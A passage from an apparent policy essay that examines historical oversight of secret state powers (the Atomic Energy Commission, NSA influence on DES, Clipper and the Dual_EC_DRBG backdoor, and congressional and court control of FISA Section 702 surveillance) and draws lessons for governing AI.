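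President Bill Clinton set up the committee in 1994 and gave it access to secret files. In its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, the committee counted nearly 4,000 federally sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses of radioactive tracers and probably did no physical harm. But in some studies, patients died soon after large doses, and some children received doses that raised their risk of thyroid cancer by more than doctors would now accept. The government also secretly and deliberately released radiation into the environment several hundred times.

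At least several hundred uranium miners died of lung cancer after breathing radon underground. Government researchers were studying the miners at the time, and the radon levels were well above those known to be dangerous. The government did not require ventilation or give the miners adequate warning.

Secrecy was only partly to blame for this. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors commonly used patients in research without telling them. The committee found that government researchers had worked hard, and mostly successfully, to keep the risks low. It also found very few cases after about 1950 in which officials formally classified the existence of an experiment.

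The full *ACHRE Report* describes AEC officials who said publicly that secrecy was only for national security, while privately citing lawsuits and public relations. The AEC denied that it sponsored human experiments at all, even as one of its own divisions advertised their success. In 1947 it set a requirement of written "informed consent", which officials barely circulated to researchers but later used to decide which old experiments they could declassify. The plutonium injections stayed secret because they did not meet the requirement.

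The American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee as writing that physical harm from the radiation was "probably less than the damage" done by secrecy and later dishonesty. That is hard to accept for the miners, but more plausible for the deliberate releases, which probably didn't directly injure members of the public in the cases where researchers have reconstructed the doses. Almost fifty years after the plutonium injections, Clinton apologised and the government settled with the families of 16 of the 18 patients, according to the Clinton administration's *Building Public Trust*.

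### The Oppenheimer hearing

The AEC's control of secrets also gave it power over scientists. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the AEC's main panel of scientific advisers. In 1949 he and the panel advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the AEC suspended his security clearance, citing his past Communist associations and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

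A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in spring 1954. The AEC's lawyer could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers, who had no clearance, couldn't see. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's phone and passed on what he discussed with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one, the day before his contract as a consultant was due to expire.

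The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had real reason for concern about Oppenheimer, who had lied to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. But it could have stopped consulting him without a hearing. The 1954 hearing made it look dangerous for other scientists to give the government unwelcome advice about a weapon. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision to revoke his security clearance, finding that the AEC had broken its own rules.

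### Promoter and regulator

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: continuing the weapons programme, promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from them. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, so this is an official verdict, but it also justifies their employer's existence.

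In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an advanced reactor called a fast breeder within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

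When Congress asked for the experts' report, the AEC offered it only if Congress would keep it confidential, and refused to give it to Michigan's governor at all. In August the commissioners voted three to one to allow construction, provided the company resolved the safety questions before running the plant. One commissioner admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit this way, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, although no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

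The AEC similarly tried to conceal tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 which suggested that the emergency cooling in ordinary reactors might not work. In a small model of a reactor, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak and never reached the core. The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, so the results were a warning but didn't prove that the cooling would fail in one. The AEC tried to keep them from the public and even from its own congressional committee, which it was legally obliged to keep informed. At the time, it was seeking money for breeder reactors and had already diverted funds to them from safety research on ordinary ones.

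The AEC did respond to the danger within months, setting temporary limits that forced some plants to run at lower power, and it later held 135 days of public hearings. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, told the hearings he had been surprised by how many people in the government's own laboratories shared his doubts. The government already had the necessary expertise, but managers had reasons not to want the results made public.

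Congressional staff considered splitting the agency as early as 1956 but decided against it, mainly because they thought a pure regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), later presented a split as the answer to growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the industry and promoting it. President Gerald Ford signed the law in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and development (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

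The split did not extend to weapons production, the most secret part of the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Governing Legislation* notes that the NRC does not regulate defence facilities, so the department that made nuclear weapons went on supervising the safety of its own plants. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats near Denver, over suspected environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty. The raid is some evidence that security agencies can be good enforcers, at least when they don't make the product themselves.

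### What did nuclear secrecy prevent?

The best defence of this oversight is that nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, and few countries have built their own. Nuclear secrets were also worth protecting. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed on enough information that the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

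But those thefts happened under the Army, when security was about as strict as it ever got. Fuchs had a clearance, just as the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI worked there. Extreme secrecy did not remove the risk from insiders, although without it the Soviets might have learned more, or sooner.

It is also hard to tell how much keeping information secret contributed to the later success. In the 1960s a government laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Getting the plutonium or enriched uranium was much harder, so guarding the material probably mattered more than guarding the ideas. But by the mid-1960s a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Some officials suspected it had gone to Israel, though investigators never proved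 it.

A model's weights are the nearest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium. The nuclear record supports strict protection of weights much more strongly than it supports secrecy about a model's dangers, because the Atomic Energy Commission abused secrecy about nuclear dangers.

### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

Cryptography raised a similar difficulty because academics could work out things that the NSA wanted to keep secret. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations examined public cryptography and nuclear secrecy in the same report. The NSA never got a "born secret" rule for codes, but it had influence in other ways.

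In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted a design, and the bureau, which had little expertise of its own, asked the NSA to evaluate it. The government adopted the resulting cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and banks used it for decades.

A cipher's key is a secret number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. According to the NSA's internal history, IBM wanted 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. That gave about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 1/256 as many as 64 bits would have allowed. In 1977 two academic cryptographers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Few organisations other than intelligence agencies would have built one. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier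 Foundation could find a key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

Many people also wrongly suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the tables that DES uses to scramble data. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, which looks for patterns in how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed in 1994 that the designers had known of the attack twenty years earlier, had built the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet after talks with the NSA. People involved disagree about how much of the strengthening was the NSA's work.

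The NSA helped users again in 1995, when it corrected a standard for checking that nobody has altered a file. It didn't explain why, but three years later French researchers found an attack that worked on the old version and not on the corrected one.

The NSA gave good advice about DES's tables, where a flaw might have helped any skilled mathematician, including a Soviet one. Its advice about the key was self-interested, since a short key mostly helped whoever could afford the biggest computers, which at the time was the NSA.

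### Clipper and the export rules

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Two agencies, NIST and the Treasury, would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to police who had legal authority to listen. Splitting the key was a safeguard because no agency could listen alone, but both agencies holding the halves were part of the executive branch.

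A small panel of outside experts examined the cipher and found no serious weakness, but everyone else had to rely on their judgment. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, got a chip to test and found a flaw in the access system. A user could make the chip encrypt a call without giving the police a working way in. Few customers wanted the product, and the plan soon collapsed.

The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition and consulted the NSA on export licences. American companies therefore often sold weaker products abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to fall back on the old export-grade encryption, long after the government had relaxed the export rules.

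The controls also covered publication. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he would need a licence. He sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment. President Clinton then moved the controls to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, but they stayed much the same and Bernstein continued his case. An appeals panel sided with him in 1999, mainly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's case helped change policy, but it left no binding precedent against licensing code.

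### Dual_EC_DRBG

The most damaging case concerned a random number generator. Encryption programs make their keys from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST approved four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had developed.

This generator relied on two constants whose origin the standard didn't explain. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose them could have kept a secret number linking the two. Anyone who knew that number could predict all of the generator's later output from a short sample, while to everyone else the output would look close enough to random. This would suit the NSA, because it could read its targets' messages while foreign spies, in theory, could not.

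The NSA supplied the generator and its constants. A budget document leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 describes a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

The backdoor is an inference, since nobody outside the government has shown that the NSA kept the secret number and the agency has never admitted it. Most cryptographers think the NSA did keep it. An innocent explanation is hard to believe because the generator was slow, its constants had no public justification, and the NSA kept supporting it after 2007. Michael Wertheimer, a former director of research at the NSA, later called that continued support regrettable but did not concede that there was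 a backdoor.

The US also lost exclusive control of the weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with its software. Researchers found that Juniper had used the generator with a constant of its own, and that someone had replaced that constant with another. Whoever did so could probably decrypt traffic from Juniper's customers, who included parts of the US government.

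In September 2013, soon after the story came out, NIST denied ever deliberately weakening a standard, advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. It proposed removing the generator in April 2014 and did so in 2015. Outside experts who reviewed NIST's work told it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself, and to feel free to reject that advice.

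NIST, a civilian agency, had formal authority over the standard all along, and the NSA was only an adviser. But NIST trusted the NSA's expertise over a warning that was public for six years. CAISI is part of NIST, and if it lacks the resources to check the NSA's technical claims about AI models, putting it nominally in charge may change very little.

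## Can Congress control a secret surveillance power? The case of Section 702

Congress is in a much stronger position to control the security agencies than NIST was to resist the NSA. It can end a surveillance power by declining to renew it, cut an agency's budget and question its director under oath. Section 702 is a fair test of whether these tools work, because Congress wrote the law, has revisited it every few years since 2008 and employs staff with security clearances to monitor it.

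### The tools Congress gave itself

The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Their members and cleared staff can read classified documents, and the law requires the agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". But presidents may tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations, and the Bush administration briefed similarly small groups about Stellar Wind. After one of these briefings, in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He said he couldn't properly judge the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy so that he could later prove he had objected.

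The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 gave judges a role in approving foreign intelligence surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government must generally show a court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

Congress has also put expiry dates on many surveillance powers, so the agencies have to ask for them again. It has made most of its changes to Section 702 when the power came up for renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

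An expiry date helped Congress pass the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could get only those linked to a specific search term, such as a suspect's number. But in 2018 the NSA found that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and it deleted three years' worth. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) later reported that the new system had cost $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. The NSA shut the system down in 2019, and Congress let the power expire the next year.

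### Knowing what to ask

Congress might have ended the bulk collection sooner if more of its members had known about it. In 2011 the administration prepared a classified paper on the programme for members to read before they voted to renew the law behind it, but the House Intelligence Committee didn't share it with the rest of the House.

Members of Congress who did know about the surveillance couldn't say so publicly. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false because he sat on the Intelligence Committee. His office had sent Clapper the question the day before and afterwards invited him to correct his answer. Clapper corrected it only after Edward Snowden's leak three months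 later. He first called it the "least untruthful" answer he could give in public, later said he had been thinking of Section 702 instead, and was never prosecuted.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, so Wyden could have revealed the programme there. But he would have risked losing his place on the committee, and with it his access to the secret information he needed to oversee the programme.

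The Senate committee also struggled to protect its own work. From 2009 its staff investigated the CIA's treatment of terrorism suspects after 2001, using computers that the CIA supplied in a building it controlled. They found an internal CIA review that supported some of their conclusions. The agency said it had never meant to share the review, and in January 2014 CIA employees searched the investigators' part of the network to find out how they had got it.

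Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, complained in public, and CIA director John Brennan dismissed the accusation. In July the agency's inspector general confirmed that five employees had improperly accessed the investigators' files, and Brennan apologised. A review board he appointed then recommended punishing none of them.

Feinstein's committee published a long summary of its findings that December anyway, and in 2015 Congress restricted how American officials may interrogate prisoners. So a determined committee can finish an investigation that an agency resists, even if it takes more than five years. A committee investigating how an agency used AI would probably depend on the agency even more, because the models and their logs would be stored on classified networks.

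### How Section 702 works

The programme has four steps:

1. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the surveillance court a certification. It describes the kinds of foreign intelligence they want and the rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what they collect. The judges approve the rules, but not the individual targets.
2. Analysts choose the targets, who must be foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. Suppose one target is a shipping agent in Dubai who might know about missile parts. Nobody has to suspect him of a crime. The government gives his email address to an American email provider, which must hand over his messages.
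3. The shipping agent writes to his cousin, a US citizen in Ohio. The government gets her side of the conversation as well, and calls this "incidental" collection. The law forbids targeting the shipping agent as a way of spying on her, but the agencies can keep her messages under the approved rules.
4. Months later an FBI agent types the cousin's name into the database. This is a query. It needs no warrant, although the government would need one to demand the same emails from her provider in an ordinary criminal case.

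The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies have never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages they hold, though Wyden has been asking for one since 2011. Congress has therefore renewed the law several times without knowing how many of its constituents the programme affects.

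The FBI can search only part of what the programme collects. In 2022 it received the messages of about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations. But most of the debate is about the FBI's searches, because it is the agency most likely to use what it finds against someone in the United States.

### What the FBI did with it

FBI staff may search for an American only if they have a proper purpose, keep the search reasonably narrow, and have specific reasons to expect foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In a September 2021 order, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2021) wrote that the bureau "has not consistently complied" with this standard. Three years earlier, the court had found that it couldn't approve the FBI's rules, as the bureau applied them, under either FISA or the Fourth Amendment because of repeated improper searches. The government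 admitted that those searches generally came from "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard.

One of the searches behind the 2018 finding used identifiers for more than 70,000 people with access to FBI buildings and systems. The FBI's own lawyers had advised against the search. The court made the FBI change its procedures before it would approve them, but improper searches continued.

A later opinion, from April 2022, describes a search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran it said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the identifiers searched had enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search. The public learned of this in May 2023, when the intelligence director's office published a redacted version of the opinion, according to ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2021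 FISA Section 702 Certification* (2023).

People often cite this opinion for the claim that the FBI made 278,000 improper searches. Locke Step's newsletter essay *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* uses the figure that way, but accounts differ on whether it counts only improper searches or all searches. The donor search shows the problem more clearly than the total, because one badly justified decision affected 19,000 people.

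Totals for all searches are also hard to interpret because the FBI can run thousands of names at once with a single justification, and each name counts as a search. *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022) notes that about 1.9 million search terms in the first half of 2021 related to foreign hackers' attacks on critical infrastructure. The Justice Department reviewed those large batches and found they followed the rules. The FBI may have been looking for victims to warn, so a high total doesn't necessarily indicate abuse.

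Government lawyers discovered many of the improper searches by reviewing the FBI's records and reported them to the court, which is how the checks are supposed to work. But Congress didn't write stronger limits into law until 2024, although the court had objected in 2018.

### Did the reforms work?

The FBI started changing its practices before Congress acted. In 2021 and 2022 it stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, made staff write down their reasons for searching it, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its internal auditors then found that 96% of searches followed the rules, up 14 percentage points from their first audit, according to HSToday.

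The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 turned much of this into law. It generally requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for Americans, and FBI staff usually can't run such a search solely to find evidence of an ordinary crime. According to ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, anyone involved in an improper search immediately loses access to raw FISA data while the FBI reviews what happened.

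The House nearly went further, but an amendment to require a warrant for most searches failed in a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

The same act ordered an independent review, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General published in October as *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) quotes the review's conclusion that the FBI no longer seemed to be engaged in the "widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier. Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. In 2026, PCLOB staff also found that requiring advance approval had helped reduce violations and that the FBI's auditing had become more thorough, according to the headings of the PCLOB report.

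The number of searches also fell, by the FBI's count, from 119,383 in the year to November 2022 to 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The number rose to 7,413 the following year, according to an FBI letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). That is still about 94% below the 2022 figure.

This is the best evidence that Congress can make a security agency behave better. The new rules were specific, each search left a record, and someone outside the FBI read them. But the inspector general's 98.6% compliance figure came from the Justice Department's own reviews, which the inspector general examined without rechecking every search. The inspector general also found that the FBI's internal auditing office was short of staff and that the bureau was folding it into another division, IBTimes UK reports.

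FBI leaders had also considered letting supervisors who aren't lawyers approve some searches. They told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they had decided against this for now but might return to it. Compliance had improved after the FBI limited approvals to lawyers, so relaxing that rule could undo some of the progress without a new vote in Congress.

A high compliance rate also allows more improper searches as the total number of searches grows. At 98.6%, the FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 would include about 104 improper ones. If software ran searches that analysts now type by hand, an agency could reach a hypothetical 10 million searches, of which 140,000 would be improper. Most of these errors might still be harmless typing mistakes, but reviewers who can examine 104 cases carefully could only sample 140,000.

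### Searches that nobody logged

These figures cover only the searches that the FBI recorded. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly ruled that the agencies had been using filters to reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications or records. The ruling is still secret, so the details come from press reports and hints from a few senators.

The filters seem to work like those in an online shop. An analyst searches for messages involving a foreign target or topic, which doesn't count as a search for an American. Then she narrows the results to one person who appears in them, such as the cousin in Ohio. A separate court opinion declassified in 2025 describes an FBI "participants filter" that let agents pick out people in contact with targets and read their messages, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

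The court reportedly held that narrowing results to one American's messages was a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. It still let the programme run for another year. The government has a reasonable argument against the ruling. An analyst may already read everything in a properly chosen set of results, so filtering them reveals nothing she couldn't have found by scrolling. But if the first search returns 50,000 messages, nobody will scroll through them all, and a filter lets her find one American's in seconds. The Justice Department appealed, and no outcome is public.

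Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a highly critical article, says that the FBI, CIA and NSA all used such tools. Because searches made with them weren't logged, auditors couldn't review them and the annual totals didn't include them. Nobody outside the government can tell how much of the fall in recorded searches came from analysts searching less and how much from their using filters instead.

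Eight days after the ruling, the administration issued the fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9%. According to IBTimes UK, Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets on Section 702 issued that month mentioned the court's findings. FBI Director Kash Patel later told Congress that the court itself had found the bureau's searches more than 99% compliant. Both percentages may be accurate for the searches that reviewers saw.

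Congress had anticipated this kind of secrecy, and the law gave the government 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had asked for it by 15 May. Attorney General Todd Blanche told the Senate in July that he expected to publish it before the deadline, but by early December the ruling was more than eleven weeks late.

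Wyden, who sits on the Intelligence Committee, warned colleagues on 15 April, before the House's first votes on renewal, that the court had found "major compliance problems". But as in 2013, he couldn't tell voters what the problems were, and other members had little to show constituents who asked why they were voting for or against the law. A duty to publish is much less useful when missing the deadline has no consequence.

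A law on searching AI incident reports would need to close the gap that the filters exposed, which AI summaries could widen. It could cover any process that picks out a particular American's data and require the system to record each use automatically.

### The value of the programme

Supporters of Section 702 have a strong case that it works. It contributes to 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary the president receives each day, according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026). The government credits it with helping to find Ayman al-Zawahiri, the al-Qaeda leader the United States killed in 2022, and to recover most of the ransom that hackers took from Colonial Pipeline in 2021. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has said that losing the power would put American forces at greater risk, according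 to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*.

The 63% figure shows that analysts use the information often, but not how many of those articles would have reached the same conclusions without it. It also measures the value of collecting foreigners' messages, which few members of Congress want to stop. Representative Brad Knott, a Republican, calls the programme "undeniably useful" but thinks it will violate Americans' rights without proper checks. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) quotes both him and Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel who strongly opposes the warrant rule.

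Baker argues that the government shouldn't need a warrant to look at information it has already lawfully collected. A warrant may also be hard to get in practice. An agent who finds that foreign hackers have attacked a hospital may want to search that information for mentions of the hospital at once, but there is no probable cause to think the hospital did anything wrong.

A law could meet the practical worry fairly easily by making exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent. Some proposals would also require a warrant only when a search finds something and the agent wants to read it. Baker's legal argument is harder to answer, but it assumes that collecting the American's messages was justified for the agent's current purpose. No judge ever considered the cousin in Ohio, whose emails the government got without a warrant because it was watching someone else.

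In 2023 the PCLOB found that the programme "poses significant privacy and civil liberties risks", as Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) notes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, points instead to the 56 reforms Congress made in 2024. Both can be right, because the inspector general's findings suggest that the reforms greatly reduced careless searches, while the filters suggest that rules about one kind of search can miss another with much the same effect.

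Most of the people whose messages the programme collects are foreigners abroad, and a warrant rule would give them no more protection than they have now, even if they use American email services.

### The law expired but the collection continued

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and opponents of warrantless searches hoped to use the deadline to win a warrant requirement. Congress extended it by ten days and then until June, while both chambers argued over the terms.

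| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | House: five more years, with limited reforms | Blocked by more than a dozen Republicans |
| 17 April | House: 18 months, with no changes | Failed; about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats |
| 29 April | House: three more years, with stricter rules for FBI searches | Passed, 235 to 191 |
| 5 June | Senate: begin considering the House bill | Failed, 47 to 52 |
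| 11 June | House: a short extension | Failed, 198 to 218 |

The bill that passed the House in April would have required FBI lawyers, rather than supervisors, to approve searches for information about Americans. It would have made knowingly breaking the search rules punishable by up to five years in prison, but it had no warrant requirement. It also included an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, which Republican leaders added to win votes.

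The disagreement in June was mostly about who would run the system. Trump had just chosen Bill Pulte, the housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence (DNI), and Democrats refused to renew the law while he had the job. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that even John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told reporters "We don't need a weaponized DNI". On 11 June, the day the House rejected the last extension, Trump nominated Jay Clayton as the permanent director. The expiry date therefore probably gave Congress some influence over who now leads the government's work on AI, but it produced no new limits on searches.

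Section 702 expired for the first time on 12 June, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). But the agencies kept collecting communications, because a rule Congress wrote long ago lets existing court approvals run until they end. The court's March approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply, and risk a fine of $250,000 a day if they refuse.

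Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported in April that some phone companies had warned they might stop cooperating because of the legal risk. They don't seem to have done so on any large scale. Clayton told a hearing in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the number of foreign communications collected. Glenn Gerstell, another former NSA general counsel, had said in June that the lapse was not a "horrific risk" but that Congress was irresponsible to take any avoidable risk.

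The transition rule is sensible because it prevents a dispute in Congress from suddenly cutting off intelligence. But it also weakens the expiry date as a check, since members can let the law expire and almost nothing changes for nine months. Congress would face the same tradeoff with any new power over AI. If it wanted an expiry date to restrain an agency's use of incident reports, it could end access to old reports when the law expires, while allowing safety testing to continue.

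Members' willingness to restrain the agencies has also depended on who was president. Trump wrote "KILL FISA" in 2024, when Joe Biden was in office, but asked for an extension without changes in 2026. Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, voted for the warrant amendment in 2024 but said in March 2026 that he would renew the law as it was. House Democrats helped defeat that amendment under Biden, according to Reason, and many of them refused to extend the law two years later under Trump.

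### Renewal through the defence bill

After the Democrats won both chambers in November, supporters of the programme had reason to hurry. Himes told Republicans that the law would look "very different" if they waited for the new Congress. Clayton, Blanche and CIA Director John Ratcliffe wrote to congressional leaders warning that delay would endanger lives, and asked them to act by 9 December, according to Locke Step.

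Republican senator Mike Rounds proposed adding the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, opposes the plan and argues that the new Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Warner said renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill, though he didn't name one. Another senior Democrat, Senator Dick Durbin, doubted that a renewal could pass that year at all, and the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed putting it in the defence bill.

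On 12 November a coalition of 27 groups, including the ACLU, asked congressional leaders not to use the defence bill to renew Section 702, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Their objection is a good one, because members usually can't amend the final version of the bill, so anyone who wanted a warrant rule would have to vote against the whole defence budget to show it. Congress also used the defence bill for a short extension in 2023.

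Neither chamber's version of the bill contained Section 702 in late October. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that at the start of December negotiators were still working on the final text, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill. By 4 December they had not announced whether the bill would renew Section 702.

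Supporters warn that waiting until the new year could leave too little time before the court's approval ends on 17 March. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center disagrees, saying that if the government applies for a new approval, the old one continues until the court rules. If Congress and the court both declined to extend the programme, the agencies would generally have to seek a separate order for each target and show probable cause, as FISA required before 2008. That would be impractical for most of today's 350,000 targets.

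On 6 June, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, urged the administration to prepare an executive order, "if necessary", authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Their committees are supposed to make sure the agencies follow the law Congress wrote. If a president replaced an expired surveillance law with his own order, much as Bush bypassed FISA in 2001, opponents would have to ask the courts to stop him.

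## Can courts control surveillance technology?

American judges have limited one surveillance technology after another, but usually at least ten years after the authorities began using it. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, which rarely happens while the surveillance is secret. According to Bigo, Mc Cluskey and Tréguer in *Intelligence Oversight in Times of Transnational Impunity*, legal scholars tend to see the judiciary as the branch of government least able to hold security agencies to account, although its role has grown since 2001.

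Judges can also approve surveillance before it starts. The US surveillance court does this for some foreign intelligence work, and Britain and Germany have their own systems.

### From phone taps to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a judge's warrant before they carry out a search. The main dispute over each new surveillance device has been whether using it counts as a search.

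In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that wiretapping was not a search under the Fourth Amendment if agents neither entered the suspect's property nor took anything. Federal agents had listened for months to the phones of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle during Prohibition. They had attached their wires in an office basement and on streets near the homes they tapped. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in dissent that the government might one day be able to copy the papers in a locked drawer without opening it.

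The Court changed its mind in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a Los Angeles phone booth to record Charles Katz passing on illegal bets. The justices held that the Constitution protects people, not places. Since then, courts have mostly asked whether someone had an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

*Katz* left open whether wiretaps in national security cases required a warrant. The Supreme Court answered that question in 1972 in the Keith case. Prosecutors had charged three members of the White Panthers, a radical group, with plotting to destroy government property, and accused one of them of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The Attorney General had approved wiretaps without a warrant. The government argued that judges didn't know enough to assess security threats and that sharing secrets with them would risk leaks.

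The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that if senior officials can't explain a threat to a judge, there may not be good grounds for the surveillance. The government dropped the charges rather than reveal what it had overheard. But the ruling covered only domestic groups, and Congress didn't regulate surveillance of foreign powers and their agents until it passed FISA six years later.

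In 2005 police put a GPS tracker on a Jeep used by Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer in Washington, and followed it for 28 days. Their warrant had expired the day before. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed in 2012 that this was a search, but five relied on officers having physically attached the device to his car, and that reasoning did little to limit tracking a phone from a distance. Prosecutors then retried Jones using location records from his phone company instead. The jury couldn't agree, and he later pleaded guilty.

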